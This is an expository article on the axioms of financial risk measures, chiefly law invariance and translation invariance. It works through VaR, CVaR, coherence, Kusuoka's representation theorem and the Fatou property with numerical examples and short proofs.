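# Law invariance and translation invariance of risk measures

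## Risk measures and the three axioms

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain payoff into a single number. Banks and insurers use such rules to decide how much capital a portfolio needs, and planners use them to choose between policies with uncertain results. Under the Basel Committee's framework for market risk, a bank uses its average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Economists usually interpret the number as the gamble's "certainty equivalent", the sure amount that a decision maker finds exactly as good as the gamble. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, describe both interpretations and treat them with the same mathematics.

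Any function from payoffs to numbers would fit this description, but most would be useless, so theorists use axioms to narrow the choice. Monotonicity requires that a prospect be worth at least as much as another if it pays at least as much in every outcome. Translation invariance requires that adding a sure dollar to a prospect raise its value by exactly a dollar. Law invariance requires that two prospects with the same odds of each payoff have the same value. Several rules used in practice violate law invariance, often for a reason, even though the requirement seems obvious.

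### States, prospects and laws

A fair coin toss has two possible states of the world, heads and tails. A prospect is an uncertain payoff, which mathematicians write as a random variable, a function X that gives a payoff X(s) in each state s. Let X pay 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and let Y pay 10 on tails and nothing on heads.

As functions, X and Y differ in every state. If the coin lands tails, Y pays 10 and X pays 0. To speak of odds, we also need a probability measure on the states, called the reference probability P, which here gives each face probability 1/2. The law of a prospect is its probability distribution under P. It specifies the possible payoffs and how likely each one is, but not which state brings which payoff. X and Y have the same law: 10 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/2.

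That omission matters when someone holds more than one prospect. Although X and Y have the same law, X + Y pays 10 for certain and X + X pays 20 or nothing. So a law describes the odds of a prospect held alone, but it does not determine how that prospect combines with others.

### The axioms in formulas

Payoffs here are gains, and a larger value of ρ is better. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, state the axioms in this form:

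- Monotonicity: if X ≥ Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every constant c.
- Law invariance: if X and Y have the same law under P, then ρ(X) = ρ(Y).

("In every state" tolerates exceptions on a set of states whose total probability is zero.)

Breaking monotonicity means preferring, in at least one choice, a prospect that never pays more than the alternative and sometimes pays less. This is hard to defend. But the axiom applies to few pairs of prospects. Of the two coin prospects, X is better on heads and Y is better on tails, so monotonicity does not rank them.

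Translation invariance means that adding a sure amount c to the payoff changes the value by c. Most authors also set ρ(0) = 0, so that ρ(c) = c and ρ(X) is a certainty equivalent: subtracting the sum ρ(X) from the prospect X leaves a prospect worth exactly zero. The name is a little unfortunate, since the value changes with the payoff, and "cash additivity" and "translation equivariance" are common alternatives. The axiom also implies that sure wealth never changes how two prospects are ranked, because ρ(X + c) ≥ ρ(Y + c) holds exactly when ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). Yet many people would accept a slightly favourable coin toss for 1,000 dollars when rich and refuse it when poor, and no translation-invariant measure can represent both choices.

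A measure that satisfies both of these axioms is called "monetary". Together, but not separately, the axioms limit how much a small error in the payoffs can change the value. If X and Y never differ by more than d, then Y − d ≤ X ≤ Y + d in every state, and applying monotonicity and then translation invariance gives ρ(Y) − d ≤ ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) + d. For example, an error of at most one dollar in every payoff changes the valuation by at most one dollar.

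A risk measure ρ is law invariant under a probability measure P if ρ(X) depends only on the distribution of X under P. A person who values prospects this way is indifferent between winning 10 if a fair coin lands heads and winning 10 if it lands tails. Decision theorists call this property "probabilistic sophistication". A rule can have it under one P and lack it under another.

### Sign conventions

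Some papers write the translation axiom with a plus sign and others with a minus sign. The difference is only a matter of convention, but the sign is easy to get wrong.

Start with a measure φ of losses. Its input Z is a loss, so positive numbers are bad, and a larger φ(Z) is worse. Adding a sure loss of c makes matters worse by c, so φ(Z + c) = φ(Z) + c. Shen and colleagues use this convention, and so do Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*. To convert to gains, note that a gain of X is a loss of −X, and that a good score is the negative of a bad one. This gives ρ(X) = −φ(−X), and therefore

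ρ(X + c) = −φ(−X − c) = −[φ(−X) − c] = ρ(X) + c.

Negating both the argument and the value of the risk measure changes the sign of the constant twice, so translation invariance still holds with a plus sign. Monotonicity is preserved in the same way.

In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) begin with a set of positions that a supervisor finds acceptable, and define the risk κ(X) as the smallest sum m that makes X + m acceptable. The input X is a gain, but a larger κ(X) means more risk. Adding cash c to the position reduces the capital required by c, so κ(X + c) = κ(X) − c. Monotonicity is also reversed, since a position that pays more needs less capital. In terms of the other two measures, κ(X) = φ(−X) = −ρ(X).

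Take a bet that pays 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails, and a rule that looks only at the worst outcome:

| Convention | Input | A larger number is | Adding c to the input | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, ρ | payoff | better | adds c | −4 |
| Losses, φ | loss | worse | adds c | 4 |
| Capital, κ | payoff | worse | subtracts c | 4 |

The last two rows show the same 4, which may be why the conventions get mixed up. Benyamine and colleagues mix them in a remark in their appendix. They propose the substitution above, ρ(X) = −φ(−X), for readers who minimise costs, and then give the cost version of the axiom as φ(X + c) = φ(X) − c. That does not follow. Solving the substitution for φ gives φ(Z) = −ρ(−Z), and so

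φ(Z + c) = −ρ(−Z − c) = −[ρ(−Z) − c] = φ(Z) + c.

The quickest way to check the sign is with expected cost, which rises by c when a sure cost of c is added. The minus sign is used for capital requirements. The sign error does not affect the paper's main definitions, which are for rewards and use a plus sign.

Conversion also involves two smaller adjustments. The principle that pooling or averaging positions should not hurt is expressed as concavity when larger values are better and as convexity when larger values are worse. The other adjustment is for interest. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, point out that the simple formula assumes payoffs are already discounted. If payoffs are undiscounted and the interest rate is r, m dollars put in today become (1 + r)m at the end, so lowering the capital requirement by m takes an extra final payoff of (1 + r)m.

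### Law invariance as indifference to shuffling

When there are N states, each with probability 1/N, a prospect is a list of N payoffs, (x₁, …, x_N), and the probability of a payoff is the number of times it appears in the list divided by N. Two lists have the same law exactly when every payoff appears equally often in both, that is, when one is a rearrangement of the other. So a rule is law-invariant if and only if permuting the states never changes its value. Shen and colleagues use this equivalence to extend their results to finite state spaces.

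With the fair coin, the only nontrivial permutation swaps heads and tails. With a fair die, six different payoffs can be assigned to the six faces in 720 ways, and law invariance requires all 720 prospects to have the same value.

### Stochastic dominance

Law invariance also extends the reach of monotonicity. Say that X stochastically dominates Y if, for every threshold t, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed t. Here are two prospects on three equally likely states:

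| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 8 |

X pays less than Y in two states out of three, so monotonicity does not rank them. But if we sort each list from worst to best, X becomes (2, 5, 9) and Y becomes (1, 4, 8). X is larger at every position, so X dominates Y.

The sorting trick generalizes to prove that any monotone, law-invariant measure respects stochastic dominance. Suppose there are N equally likely states and X dominates Y. Let x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍N₎ and y₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ y₍N₎ be the sorted payoffs of X and Y.

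1. Suppose that at some position k the sorted X were behind, x₍k₎ < y₍k₎. Take the threshold t = x₍k₎. The k lowest payoffs of X do not exceed t, so X exceeds t in at most N − k states. But y₍k₎ and everything after it does exceed t, so Y exceeds t in at least N − k + 1 states. Y would then be more likely than X to exceed t, which contradicts dominance. Hence x₍k₎ ≥ y₍k₎ for every k.
2. Treat the sorted lists as prospects in their own right, with the k-th payoff in state k. By step 1, sorted X pays at least as much as sorted Y in every state, and monotonicity gives ρ(sorted X) ≥ ρ(sorted Y).
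3. Sorting only permutes the states. By law invariance ρ(X) = ρ(sorted X) and ρ(Y) = ρ(sorted Y), so ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).

Conversely, if X and Y have the same law, each dominates the other, so a measure that respects dominance must give them equal values. For a monotone measure, law invariance and respect for stochastic dominance are therefore equivalent. *Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) contains this equivalence for monetary measures, but the proof does not use translation invariance, and Shen and colleagues state their version for any monotone preference. Föllmer and Knispel prove the equivalence on a continuous state space, where quantiles replace the sorted lists. They draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and replace each prospect by its U-quantile, which leaves its law unchanged and sorts its payoffs from worst to best.

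Without law invariance the guarantee disappears. Consider the rule

ρ(Z) = 0.8 Z(1) + 0.1 Z(2) + 0.1 Z(3)

on the three states above. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the rule is monotone and translation-invariant. It gives X a value of 3.0 and Y a value of 4.1. Whoever follows it will choose Y, even though X has at least as good a chance of beating any target one cares to name. Monotonicity rules out only the cruder error of choosing a prospect that is worse state by state.

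The proof needs the assumption that states are equally likely. Shapiro (2017) points out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming* that if no two different sets of states have the same probability, two prospects share a law only when they are the same prospect, so every rule is law-invariant. For example, suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a rule values each prospect at its payoff on tails. The rule is monotone, translation-invariant and (trivially) law-invariant, yet it gives "10 on heads" the value 0 and "10 on tails" the value 10, although "10 on heads" is now the dominant prospect.

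Theorists usually avoid this by working on an "atomless" space, where any event can be split into pieces of any smaller probability. Drawing a random number between 0 and 1 along with the coin toss gives such a space. Some part of the heads event then has probability 40%, the same as tails. A rule that depends only on the average payoff on tails treats bets on these two events differently, so it is not law invariant on the larger space. It was law invariant on the original space only because no two different bets there had the same distribution.

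### The case for law invariance

Beiglböck and colleagues give two reasons for the axiom, one about what a state space is and one about what data can show.

In their account, a state space is mainly a device for representing a distribution. A fair bet for 10 can be modelled by a coin toss, by whether a die lands odd or even, or by whether a random number falls above or below one half. These are three different functions on three different spaces, but nobody thinks the choice between them changes the risk. A law-invariant rule gives all three the same value, because it is defined once on distributions and applies to any space used to model the bet. A rule that is not law-invariant can't value anything until a particular state space is specified, and its answer may depend on labels that the modeller chose for convenience.

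The statistical reason for law invariance is that observations of a payoff reveal only its law. Suppose a gambling machine has paid 10 in 503 of its last 1,000 plays and nothing in the other 497. An analyst can estimate the odds from this record, but no such record, however long, will show which internal state of the machine produced each payment. Beiglböck and colleagues conclude that a measure that uses more than the law relies on information that is not statistically identifiable. Shen and colleagues also hold that law invariance makes risk measures usable in practice, since an analyst can estimate a distribution and compute the measure from it.

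I would not want to lean on the statistical argument too hard, is what a careful reader might reply, because states often have names.

An analyst who records the state of the economy alongside each payoff can estimate their joint distribution, which contains more information than the law of the payoff alone. So the argument is much weaker against rules that depend on events anyone can record than against rules that depend on unobservable labels. The estimate of the law may also be poor. Shen and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis, when questionable models of mortgage default rates led firms to underestimate the losses on mortgage-backed securities and to hold too little capital. A law-invariant measure depends only on the payoff's law under P, so its value is the same whether that law rests on decades of data or on very little.

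Law invariance was a later addition to the theory. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties: monotonicity, translation invariance, proportionality to the size of the position, and no penalty for pooling positions. They called measures with all four "coherent". They did not fix a reference probability in advance, and without one there are no laws to compare. In *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, Kusuoka (2001) fixed a reference probability P and added law invariance to the coherent axioms. He showed that measures satisfying all of these, plus a mild continuity condition, are built from averages over the worst outcomes. Föllmer and Weber (2015) reported that most of the literature assumes law invariance, but added that risk measures are also useful when nobody knows the right P.

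## Five standard measures checked against the axioms

Five risk measures are common: the average payoff, the worst payoff, the best payoff, value at risk and conditional value at risk. Benyamine and colleagues list them among the standard measures that are monotone, translation-invariant and law-invariant, and a short argument about quantiles proves these properties for all five. The measures differ in how they behave under pooling, which means holding several prospects together.

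### Definitions and an example

The expectation E[X] is the probability-weighted average payoff. The essential infimum, ess inf X, is the worst payoff, and the essential supremum, ess sup X, is the best. Both exclude events of probability zero.

Value at risk (VaR) is the payoff at the edge of the worst outcomes. Choose a tail fraction p, such as 5%. Then VaR is the upper p-quantile, the point where the chance of getting x or less climbs above p:

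VaRₚ(X) = inf{x : P(X ≤ x) > p}.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the whole tail:

CVaRₚ(X) = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ VaRᵤ(X) du.

Föllmer and Knispel call it average value at risk, and "expected shortfall" is another common name. Many authors label both measures by the confidence level α = 1 − p, so their α = 95% corresponds to p = 5% here.

Now take 100 equally likely states. Let X pay −50 in states 1 to 4, 0 in states 5 to 10, and 10 in the other 90. At a tail fraction of 5%:

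- The expectation is (4 × (−50) + 6 × 0 + 90 × 10)/100 = 7.
- The essential infimum is −50 and the essential supremum is 10.
- VaR is 0. The chance of getting −50 or less is 4%, which is not above 5%, while the chance of getting 0 or less is 10%.
- CVaR is −40. The worst 5% consists of five states, four that pay −50 and one that pays 0, and −200/5 = −40.

The CVaR calculation uses only one of the six states that pay 0 because it counts only the part of that payoff's probability that falls in the tail. Here that part makes up one fifth of the tail, so CVaR is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−50) = −40. Averaging all payoffs at or below VaR would give −20, and averaging only those strictly below it would give −50. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) explain in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* why neither average can replace CVaR. Neither is coherent, and both can differ from CVaR when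 a single payoff's probability lies partly inside the tail and partly outside it, as often happens in models built from a finite list of scenarios.

We check the axioms on this example by making three separate changes to the original X. The first adds 3 to every payoff. The second reverses the order of the states, so that the losses fall in states 97 to 100. The third raises the payoff in state 4 from −50 to 0.

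| | X | X + 3 | X reversed | X with state 4 raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 7 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Essential infimum | −50 | −47 | −50 | −50 |
| Essential supremum | 10 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| VaR, 5% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, 5% | −40 | −37 | −40 | −30 |

Adding 3 raises every value by 3, and reversing the states changes none of them. Monotonicity requires only that no value fall in the last column, and none does. But only the expectation and CVaR rise, even though the prospect has become less dangerous. VaR would also stay at 0 if the four losses were 5,000 instead of 50, while CVaR would drop to −4,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev count this insensitivity to the size of these losses among VaR's most serious defects.

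### One proof for all five

Write q(u) for the upper u-quantile of X, so that q(u) = VaRᵤ(X). Quantiles have three properties:

1. They depend only on the law, because the definition uses nothing about X except the probabilities P(X ≤ x).
2. They shift with added cash. Since P(X + c ≤ x) = P(X ≤ x − c), every quantile of X + c is the matching quantile of X plus c.
3. They rise with the payoff. If X ≥ Y in every state, then Y ≤ x wherever X ≤ x, so P(X ≤ x) ≤ P(Y ≤ x). The probability for X therefore climbs above u no earlier than the probability for Y does, and each quantile of X is at least as large as the matching quantile of Y.

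Any weighted average of quantiles, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, is law-invariant because each quantile is. It is translation-invariant because adding c to every quantile adds c to their average, and it is monotone because nonnegative weights preserve the inequality in the third property.

All five measures are averages of this kind. With 100 equally likely states the quantiles are just the payoffs sorted from worst to best, x₍1₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍100₎, and the weights are easy to list:

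| Measure | Weights on the sorted payoffs | Weights on quantiles in general |
|---|---|---|
| Essential infimum | 1 on x₍1₎ | all at the lower end, u → 0 |
| CVaR, 5% | 1/5 on each of x₍1₎ to x₍5₎ | even over u from 0 to 0.05 |
| VaR, 5% | 1 on x₍6₎ | all at u = 0.05 |
| Expectation | 1/100 on each | even over u from 0 to 1 |
| Essential supremum | 1 on x₍100₎ | all at the upper end, u → 1 |

VaR is the sixth-worst payoff here because P(X ≤ x) exceeds 5% only once six states pay x or less. Under the lower-quantile convention, it is the fifth-worst. Both payoffs are 0, but at a tail fraction of exactly 4% the two conventions give 0 and −50. VaR is also unstable near that point under either convention. As p decreases from 5% to just under 4%, VaR jumps from 0 to −50, while CVaR falls gradually from −40 through −44.4 (at 4.5%) to −50.

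The rule 0.8 Z(1) + 0.1 Z(2) + 0.1 Z(3), which ranked a dominated prospect first, also has nonnegative weights that sum to one. But it is not law-invariant, because it assigns the weights to specific states, whereas a quantile average assigns them to ranked outcomes.

The entropic risk measure, the certainty equivalent of exponential utility, satisfies all three axioms but is not a quantile average.

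### Computing CVaR by optimisation

CVaR has a second formula that does not require anyone to find the tail first. In the gains convention it is

CVaRₚ(X) = max over z of { z − (1/p) E[(z − X)⁺] },

where (z − X)⁺ is the shortfall of X below z, or zero if X does not fall short. Föllmer and Knispel describe a family of such formulas, due to Ben-Tal and Teboulle, in terms of someone who splits an uncertain future income between a sure amount now and whatever remains later. For CVaR, the person takes z now and pays a penalty of 1/p for each unit by which the income falls short of z. Income above z earns nothing extra.

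For the example, p = 5% and the penalty is 20 per unit. Three values of z are enough, because the expression is piecewise linear and bends only at the possible payoffs:

- z = −50 leaves no shortfall, and the result is −50.
- z = 0 leaves a shortfall of 50 with probability 4%. The result is 0 − 20 × 0.04 × 50 = −40.
- z = 10 leaves a shortfall of 60 with probability 4% and of 10 with probability 6%. The result is 10 − 20 × (2.4 + 0.6) = −50.

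The maximum is −40, as before, and it occurs at z = 0, which is the VaR. In general, raising z by one small unit gains one unit now and loses 1/p units in every state where X is below z, so the expected net gain is 1 − P(X < z)/p. This is positive until P(X < z) reaches p, so the best z is a p-quantile.

Rockafellar and Uryasev first published the formula in 2000 for continuous distributions, and extended it to all distributions in the 2002 paper. Its appeal is practical. Suppose an investor wants the portfolio with the highest CVaR, given N equally likely scenarios in which the portfolio pays x₁, …, x_N. Introduce a shortfall variable sᵢ for each scenario and maximise

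z − (1/(pN)) (s₁ + … + s_N), subject to sᵢ ≥ z − xᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

If the payoffs are linear in the portfolio weights, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve even with very many scenarios. Rockafellar and Uryasev knew of no comparably efficient method for VaR in large problems.

### Pooling and coherence

A coherent measure is a monetary measure that scales with the position and never penalises pooling, so that ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). All quantile averages scale in this way, since doubling a payoff doubles each of its quantiles, so only the pooling condition can distinguish the five measures.

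Two independent bonds each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise pay 0. An investor can hold one bond, one of each, or two units of the same bond.

| | One bond | One of each | Two of the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| Essential infimum | −100 | −200 | −200 |
| Essential supremum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR, 5% | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| CVaR, 5% | −80 | −103.2 | −160 |

A single bond has a VaR of 0 because its chance of loss is below 5%. With one of each, the chance that at least one bond fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so VaR is −100. Two positions that look safe separately under VaR therefore look risky together. Worse, VaR ranks putting all the money into one bond above splitting it between the two, even though the chance of losing 200 is 4% with one bond and 0.16% with two. CVaR ranks the two portfolios in the opposite order.

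One of the shortcuts for CVaR, the average payoff at or below VaR, penalises pooling the bonds as badly as VaR does. The average is −4 for a single bond, because VaR is 0 and every outcome is included, but −8/0.0784, or about −102, for one of each.

How much this matters in practice is open to argument. Föllmer and Knispel note that if positions are jointly normal and p is at most 50%, VaR is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation and does not penalise diversification. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, studied the question in theory and by simulation, found that VaR respects pooling in most practical applications, and saw no reason to adopt a more complicated measure on this ground alone. Their finding is less reassuring when traders can choose their positions with the VaR limit in mind, because VaR does not register a loss with a probability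 just under p.

The essential supremum fails too, although the bond example does not show it. Of the two earlier coin prospects, one pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the other pays 10 on tails and nothing on heads. Each has a best payoff of 10, but together they pay 10 for certain, less than the 20 obtained by adding their separate values. The best cases of two prospects need not occur in the same state, so a measure that counts only best cases can overvalue the prospects when it values them separately.

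A quantile average over N equally likely states puts weights w₁, …, w_N on the payoffs, sorted from worst to best. It is coherent exactly when the weights never increase from w₁ to w_N.

Suppose they do increase somewhere, so that w_k < w_{k+1}. Let X lose 1 in states 1 to k and let Y lose 1 in states 2 to k + 1. Both have the value −(w₁ + … + w_k). Their sum loses 2 in k − 1 states and 1 in two more, and a little algebra gives

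ρ(X + Y) − ρ(X) − ρ(Y) = w_k − w_{k+1} < 0.

Pooling therefore increases the measured risk. VaR at 5% puts no weight on the fifth payoff and all its weight on the sixth, so k = 5 gives a counterexample.

For the other direction, write A_k for the average of the k worst payoffs, which is the CVaR at tail fraction k/N. Set w_{N+1} = 0. Rearranging the sum gives

w₁x₍1₎ + … + w_N x₍N₎ = Σ k(w_k − w_{k+1}) A_k,

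with k running from 1 to N. If the weights never increase, the coefficients k(w_k − w_{k+1}) are nonnegative, and they sum to one. The measure is then a mixture of CVaRs, and it is coherent if CVaR is.

That last point follows from the optimisation formula. Let z₁ and z₂ be the best choices for X and Y, and use z₁ + z₂ for the pooled prospect X + Y. The pooled shortfall below z₁ + z₂ is never more than the sum of the two separate shortfalls, because a surplus on one prospect can cover a deficit on the other. This choice therefore gives at least CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y), and the best choice for X + Y gives at least as much.

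### Coherent measures as worst expectations

There is another way to build a coherent measure. Take a set 𝒬 of probability measures on the states, compute the expected payoff under each, and keep the lowest:

ρ(X) = inf { E_Q[X] : Q in 𝒬 }.

The dual representation takes the lowest expected payoff over a set of probability measures Q. Each expectation is monotone, rises by c when the payoff rises by c, and scales with the position, and taking the lowest expectation preserves these properties. The lowest expectation of X + Y is also at least the sum of the lowest expectations of X and Y, because the Q that is worst for X + Y need not be the worst for X or for Y.

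Conversely, with finitely many states, every coherent measure has this form for some 𝒬. On larger spaces the result needs a continuity condition, the Fatou property, which Kusuoka credits to Delbaen. Föllmer and Knispel trace the idea back to robust statistics, where Huber proved it for finitely many scenarios under the name "upper expectations". They compare the measures in 𝒬 to stress tests. The version for convex measures, which need not scale with the position, applies a penalty to each expectation, so some stress tests count less than others.

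For the expectation, 𝒬 contains only P itself. For the essential infimum it contains every probability measure that gives probability zero to the events P does. CVaR lies between them, with the set

𝒬ₚ = { Q : Q(A) ≤ P(A)/p for every event A }.

At p = 5%, a measure in this set can make any event at most 20 times as likely as it is under P. In the 100-state example, each state can therefore have a probability of at most 1/5. The expectation is lowest when each of the four states that pay −50 has probability 1/5 and a state that pays 0 has the remaining 1/5, which gives −40 again.

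This representation also shows that coherence does not imply law invariance. The 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 rule is coherent, since it is the expectation under a single Q. It is not law-invariant, because Q gives unequal probabilities to three equally likely states. The rule becomes law-invariant if 𝒬 contains all rearrangements of these probabilities and we take the lowest expectation. The weight 0.8 then always applies to the worst payoff. The prospect X = (2, 9, 5) is still worth 3.0, but Y = (4, 1, 8) falls from 4.1 to 2.0, so X now ranks above Y, as stochastic dominance requires.

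### Kusuoka's theorem

The repaired rule puts the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the sorted payoffs. It equals 0.7 times the worst payoff plus 0.3 times the mean, by the rearrangement formula above. The worst payoff (p → 0) and the mean (p = 1) are the extreme cases of CVaR, so the rule is a mixture of CVaRs. Kusuoka proved that every coherent law-invariant measure is either a mixture of CVaRs or the lowest of several such mixtures.

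The original theorem concerns bounded prospects on a standard atomless probability space, meaning one equivalent to drawing a random number between 0 and 1. There, a measure ρ is coherent, law-invariant and has the Fatou property if and only if

ρ(X) = inf { ∫ CVaRₚ(X) m(dp) : m in M }

for some set M of probability distributions m on the tail fractions from 0 to 1. At the ends, CVaR₀ is the essential infimum and CVaR₁ the expectation.

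With N equally likely states, the whole argument takes four steps:

1. Coherence gives a set 𝒬 with ρ(X) equal to the lowest E_Q[X].
2. By law invariance, shuffling the payoffs of X does not change ρ(X). Shuffling the probabilities in Q has the same effect on E_Q[X] as shuffling the payoffs, so adding every rearrangement of every Q to 𝒬 does not lower the minimum.
3. Among all rearrangements of one Q, the lowest expectation pairs the largest probability with the worst payoff, the next largest with the next worst, and so on. This is a quantile average whose weights never increase.
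4. Any such average is a mixture of CVaRs, by the rearrangement formula.

Pichler and Shapiro (2018) confirm in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* that the theorem covers finitely many equally likely states. It can fail when the probabilities are unequal. On the earlier bent coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, the rule that values each prospect at its payoff on tails is coherent and law-invariant, but it is not built from CVaRs.

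For this kind of case, Pichler and Shapiro argue that the rule cannot extend to an atomless space. Under the rule, losing 1 on heads has value 0. On the larger space, law invariance would give the same value to losing 1 on any event of probability 60%. Two such events can cover all the states. Since pooling losses never lowers their total value, the two losses together would also have value 0, and by monotonicity so would a sure loss of 1. But translation invariance gives a sure loss of 1 the value −1.

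Kusuoka showed that M can consist of a single mixture m exactly when the measure is additive over comonotone prospects, those that never move in opposite directions from one state to another. Such prospects don't hedge each other, so pooling them brings no benefit. Föllmer and Knispel give the example of MINVAR, the expected value of the worst of several independent draws from the prospect. With two draws from the 100-state prospect, the worse one is −50 with probability 7.84% and 10 with probability 81%, so the value is −3.92 + 8.1 = 4.18. The corresponding m has density 2p, which gives large tail fractions more weight than small ones.

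One consequence of the axioms is risk aversion. For any prospect that is not constant, CVaRₚ is strictly below the expectation whenever p is less than 1. Föllmer and Knispel deduce that every coherent law-invariant measure, apart from the expectation itself, assigns every uncertain prospect a value below its average payoff. Without law invariance, this need not hold. The original 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 rule assigns the prospect (8, 1, 4) a value of 6.9, above its average payoff of 4.33.

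The other consequence singles out CVaR as a replacement for VaR. Kusuoka proved that CVaR at the same tail fraction is the most lenient coherent law-invariant measure that never gives a position a higher value than VaR does. For example, a prospect that loses 1 with probability slightly above p has a VaR of −1, so the new measure must give it a value of −1 or less. The prospect's CVaR is −1 only for tail fractions up to that probability, and is higher for larger ones. The measure must therefore have a mixture that uses only tail fractions up to about p, and all of those CVaRs are at least as strict as CVaRₚ.

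### The Fatou property

The continuity condition in Kusuoka's theorem is the Fatou property. Let X₁, X₂, … be prospects that all stay within the same bounds and converge to X. A measure has the Fatou property if, whenever each Xₙ is worth at least v, X is also worth at least v, so the value may jump up in the limit but not down.

The essential infimum and essential supremum show which jumps the Fatou property allows. Let Xₙ lose 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise pay 0. The essential infimum is −1 for every n and jumps up to 0 in the limit, which the property allows. If Xₙ instead pays 1 with probability 1/n, the essential supremum is 1 for every n and drops to 0 in the limit. The essential supremum therefore lacks the Fatou property, even though it satisfies all three axioms.

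Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi, in *Law Invariant Risk Measures have the Fatou Property*, proved that every monetary, law-invariant, concave measure has the Fatou property, at least for bounded prospects on a standard atomless space. A measure is concave if the value of an average of prospects is at least the average of their values. Every coherent measure is concave, so the Fatou condition in Kusuoka's theorem is redundant.

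Under a concave, law-invariant measure, replacing the payoffs in a group of equally likely states with their average cannot lower the value. Shifting the payoffs around the group in a cycle produces prospects with the same law, and so the same value. By concavity, the average of these prospects, which is constant on the group, has at least that value. Jouini and colleagues prove the corresponding result for atomless spaces.

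Because VaR is not concave, averaging payoffs can make it worse. In the 100-state example, replacing the ten worst payoffs with their average, −20, improves CVaR from −40 to −20 but lowers VaR from 0 to −20.

From the averaging fact, the Fatou property follows quickly:

1. Fix a small ε and divide the states into finitely many groups so that X varies by at most ε within each group. This is possible because X is bounded. Averaging X over each group changes no payoff by more than ε.
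2. Average each Xₙ over the same groups. There are only finitely many groups, so the averaged Xₙ come uniformly close to the averaged X as n grows. Their values converge too, since a monetary measure never changes by more than the largest change in the payoffs.
3. Averaging did not lower the value of any Xₙ. So if each Xₙ is worth at least v, the averaged X is worth at least v, and X itself is worth at least v − ε. Since ε was arbitrary, X is worth at least v.

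*Automatic Fatou Property of Law-Invariant Risk Measures* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) constructs a coherent law-invariant measure that lacks the Fatou property on some spaces of unbounded prospects. The measure is the expectation minus a penalty for extremely heavy lower tails, and the penalty is zero when losses are bounded. If the losses of a prospect with such a tail are capped at n, the value of the capped prospect approaches the expectation of the original as n grows. The original has a strictly lower value because it carries the penalty. *Fatou Property, representations, and extensions of law-invariant risk measures* (2017) shows that a concave law-invariant measure with the Fatou property on bounded prospects has exactly one extension that keeps concavity, law invariance and the Fatou property on Orlicz spaces, a wide class of spaces that include unbounded prospects.

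VaR is not concave, so the theorem does not apply to it. It has the Fatou property when defined by the upper quantile, but not by the lower one. If the probability of losing 1 rises towards 5% without reaching it, the lower 5% quantile stays at 0 and then drops to −1 in the limit.

The table compares the five measures, with the 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 rule on three equally likely states added for contrast.

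| Measure | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Law-invariant | Coherent | Fatou property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Essential infimum | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR (upper quantile) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Essential supremum | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 on named states | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

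## Variance, mean minus deviation and expected utility

None of the three axioms follows from the other two, although all five standard measures satisfy all three. The rule that puts weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on named states is monotone and translation-invariant but not law-invariant. Mean minus standard deviation fails only monotonicity, and the certainty equivalent of square-root utility fails only translation invariance. Longer lists of axioms often contain redundancies, as Zou (2026) notes in *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk*. For example, any measure that scales with the position and never penalises pooling is also concave.

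### Spread as a measure of risk

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is law-invariant but not translation-invariant. Adding cash does not change it, so a sure million has the same variance as a sure dollar. It also fails monotonicity, whether more variance counts as better or worse. A fair coin toss for 10 or nothing has variance 25, while any sure amount has variance 0. If more variance counted as better, the toss would rank above a sure 10, even though it never pays more than 10, and if less did, it would rank below a sure 0, even though it never pays less than 0.

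Since Harry Markowitz's 1952 work, portfolio theory has combined the mean with a measure of spread. In *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, Han, Wang and Wu (2023) study the general case, replacing the standard deviation with a deviation measure D. D is positive for every uncertain prospect and does not change when a sure amount c is added. Adding c therefore raises E[X] − D(X) by c, so the rule is translation-invariant.

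Mean minus standard deviation need not be monotone. Suppose a free ticket pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, so it scores 1 − 3 = −2. Having no ticket scores 0, so anyone who follows the rule turns down the ticket, although it cannot lose money. This happens because a penalty on dispersion also penalises the upside, which Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) list among the drawbacks of Markowitz's approach in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*.

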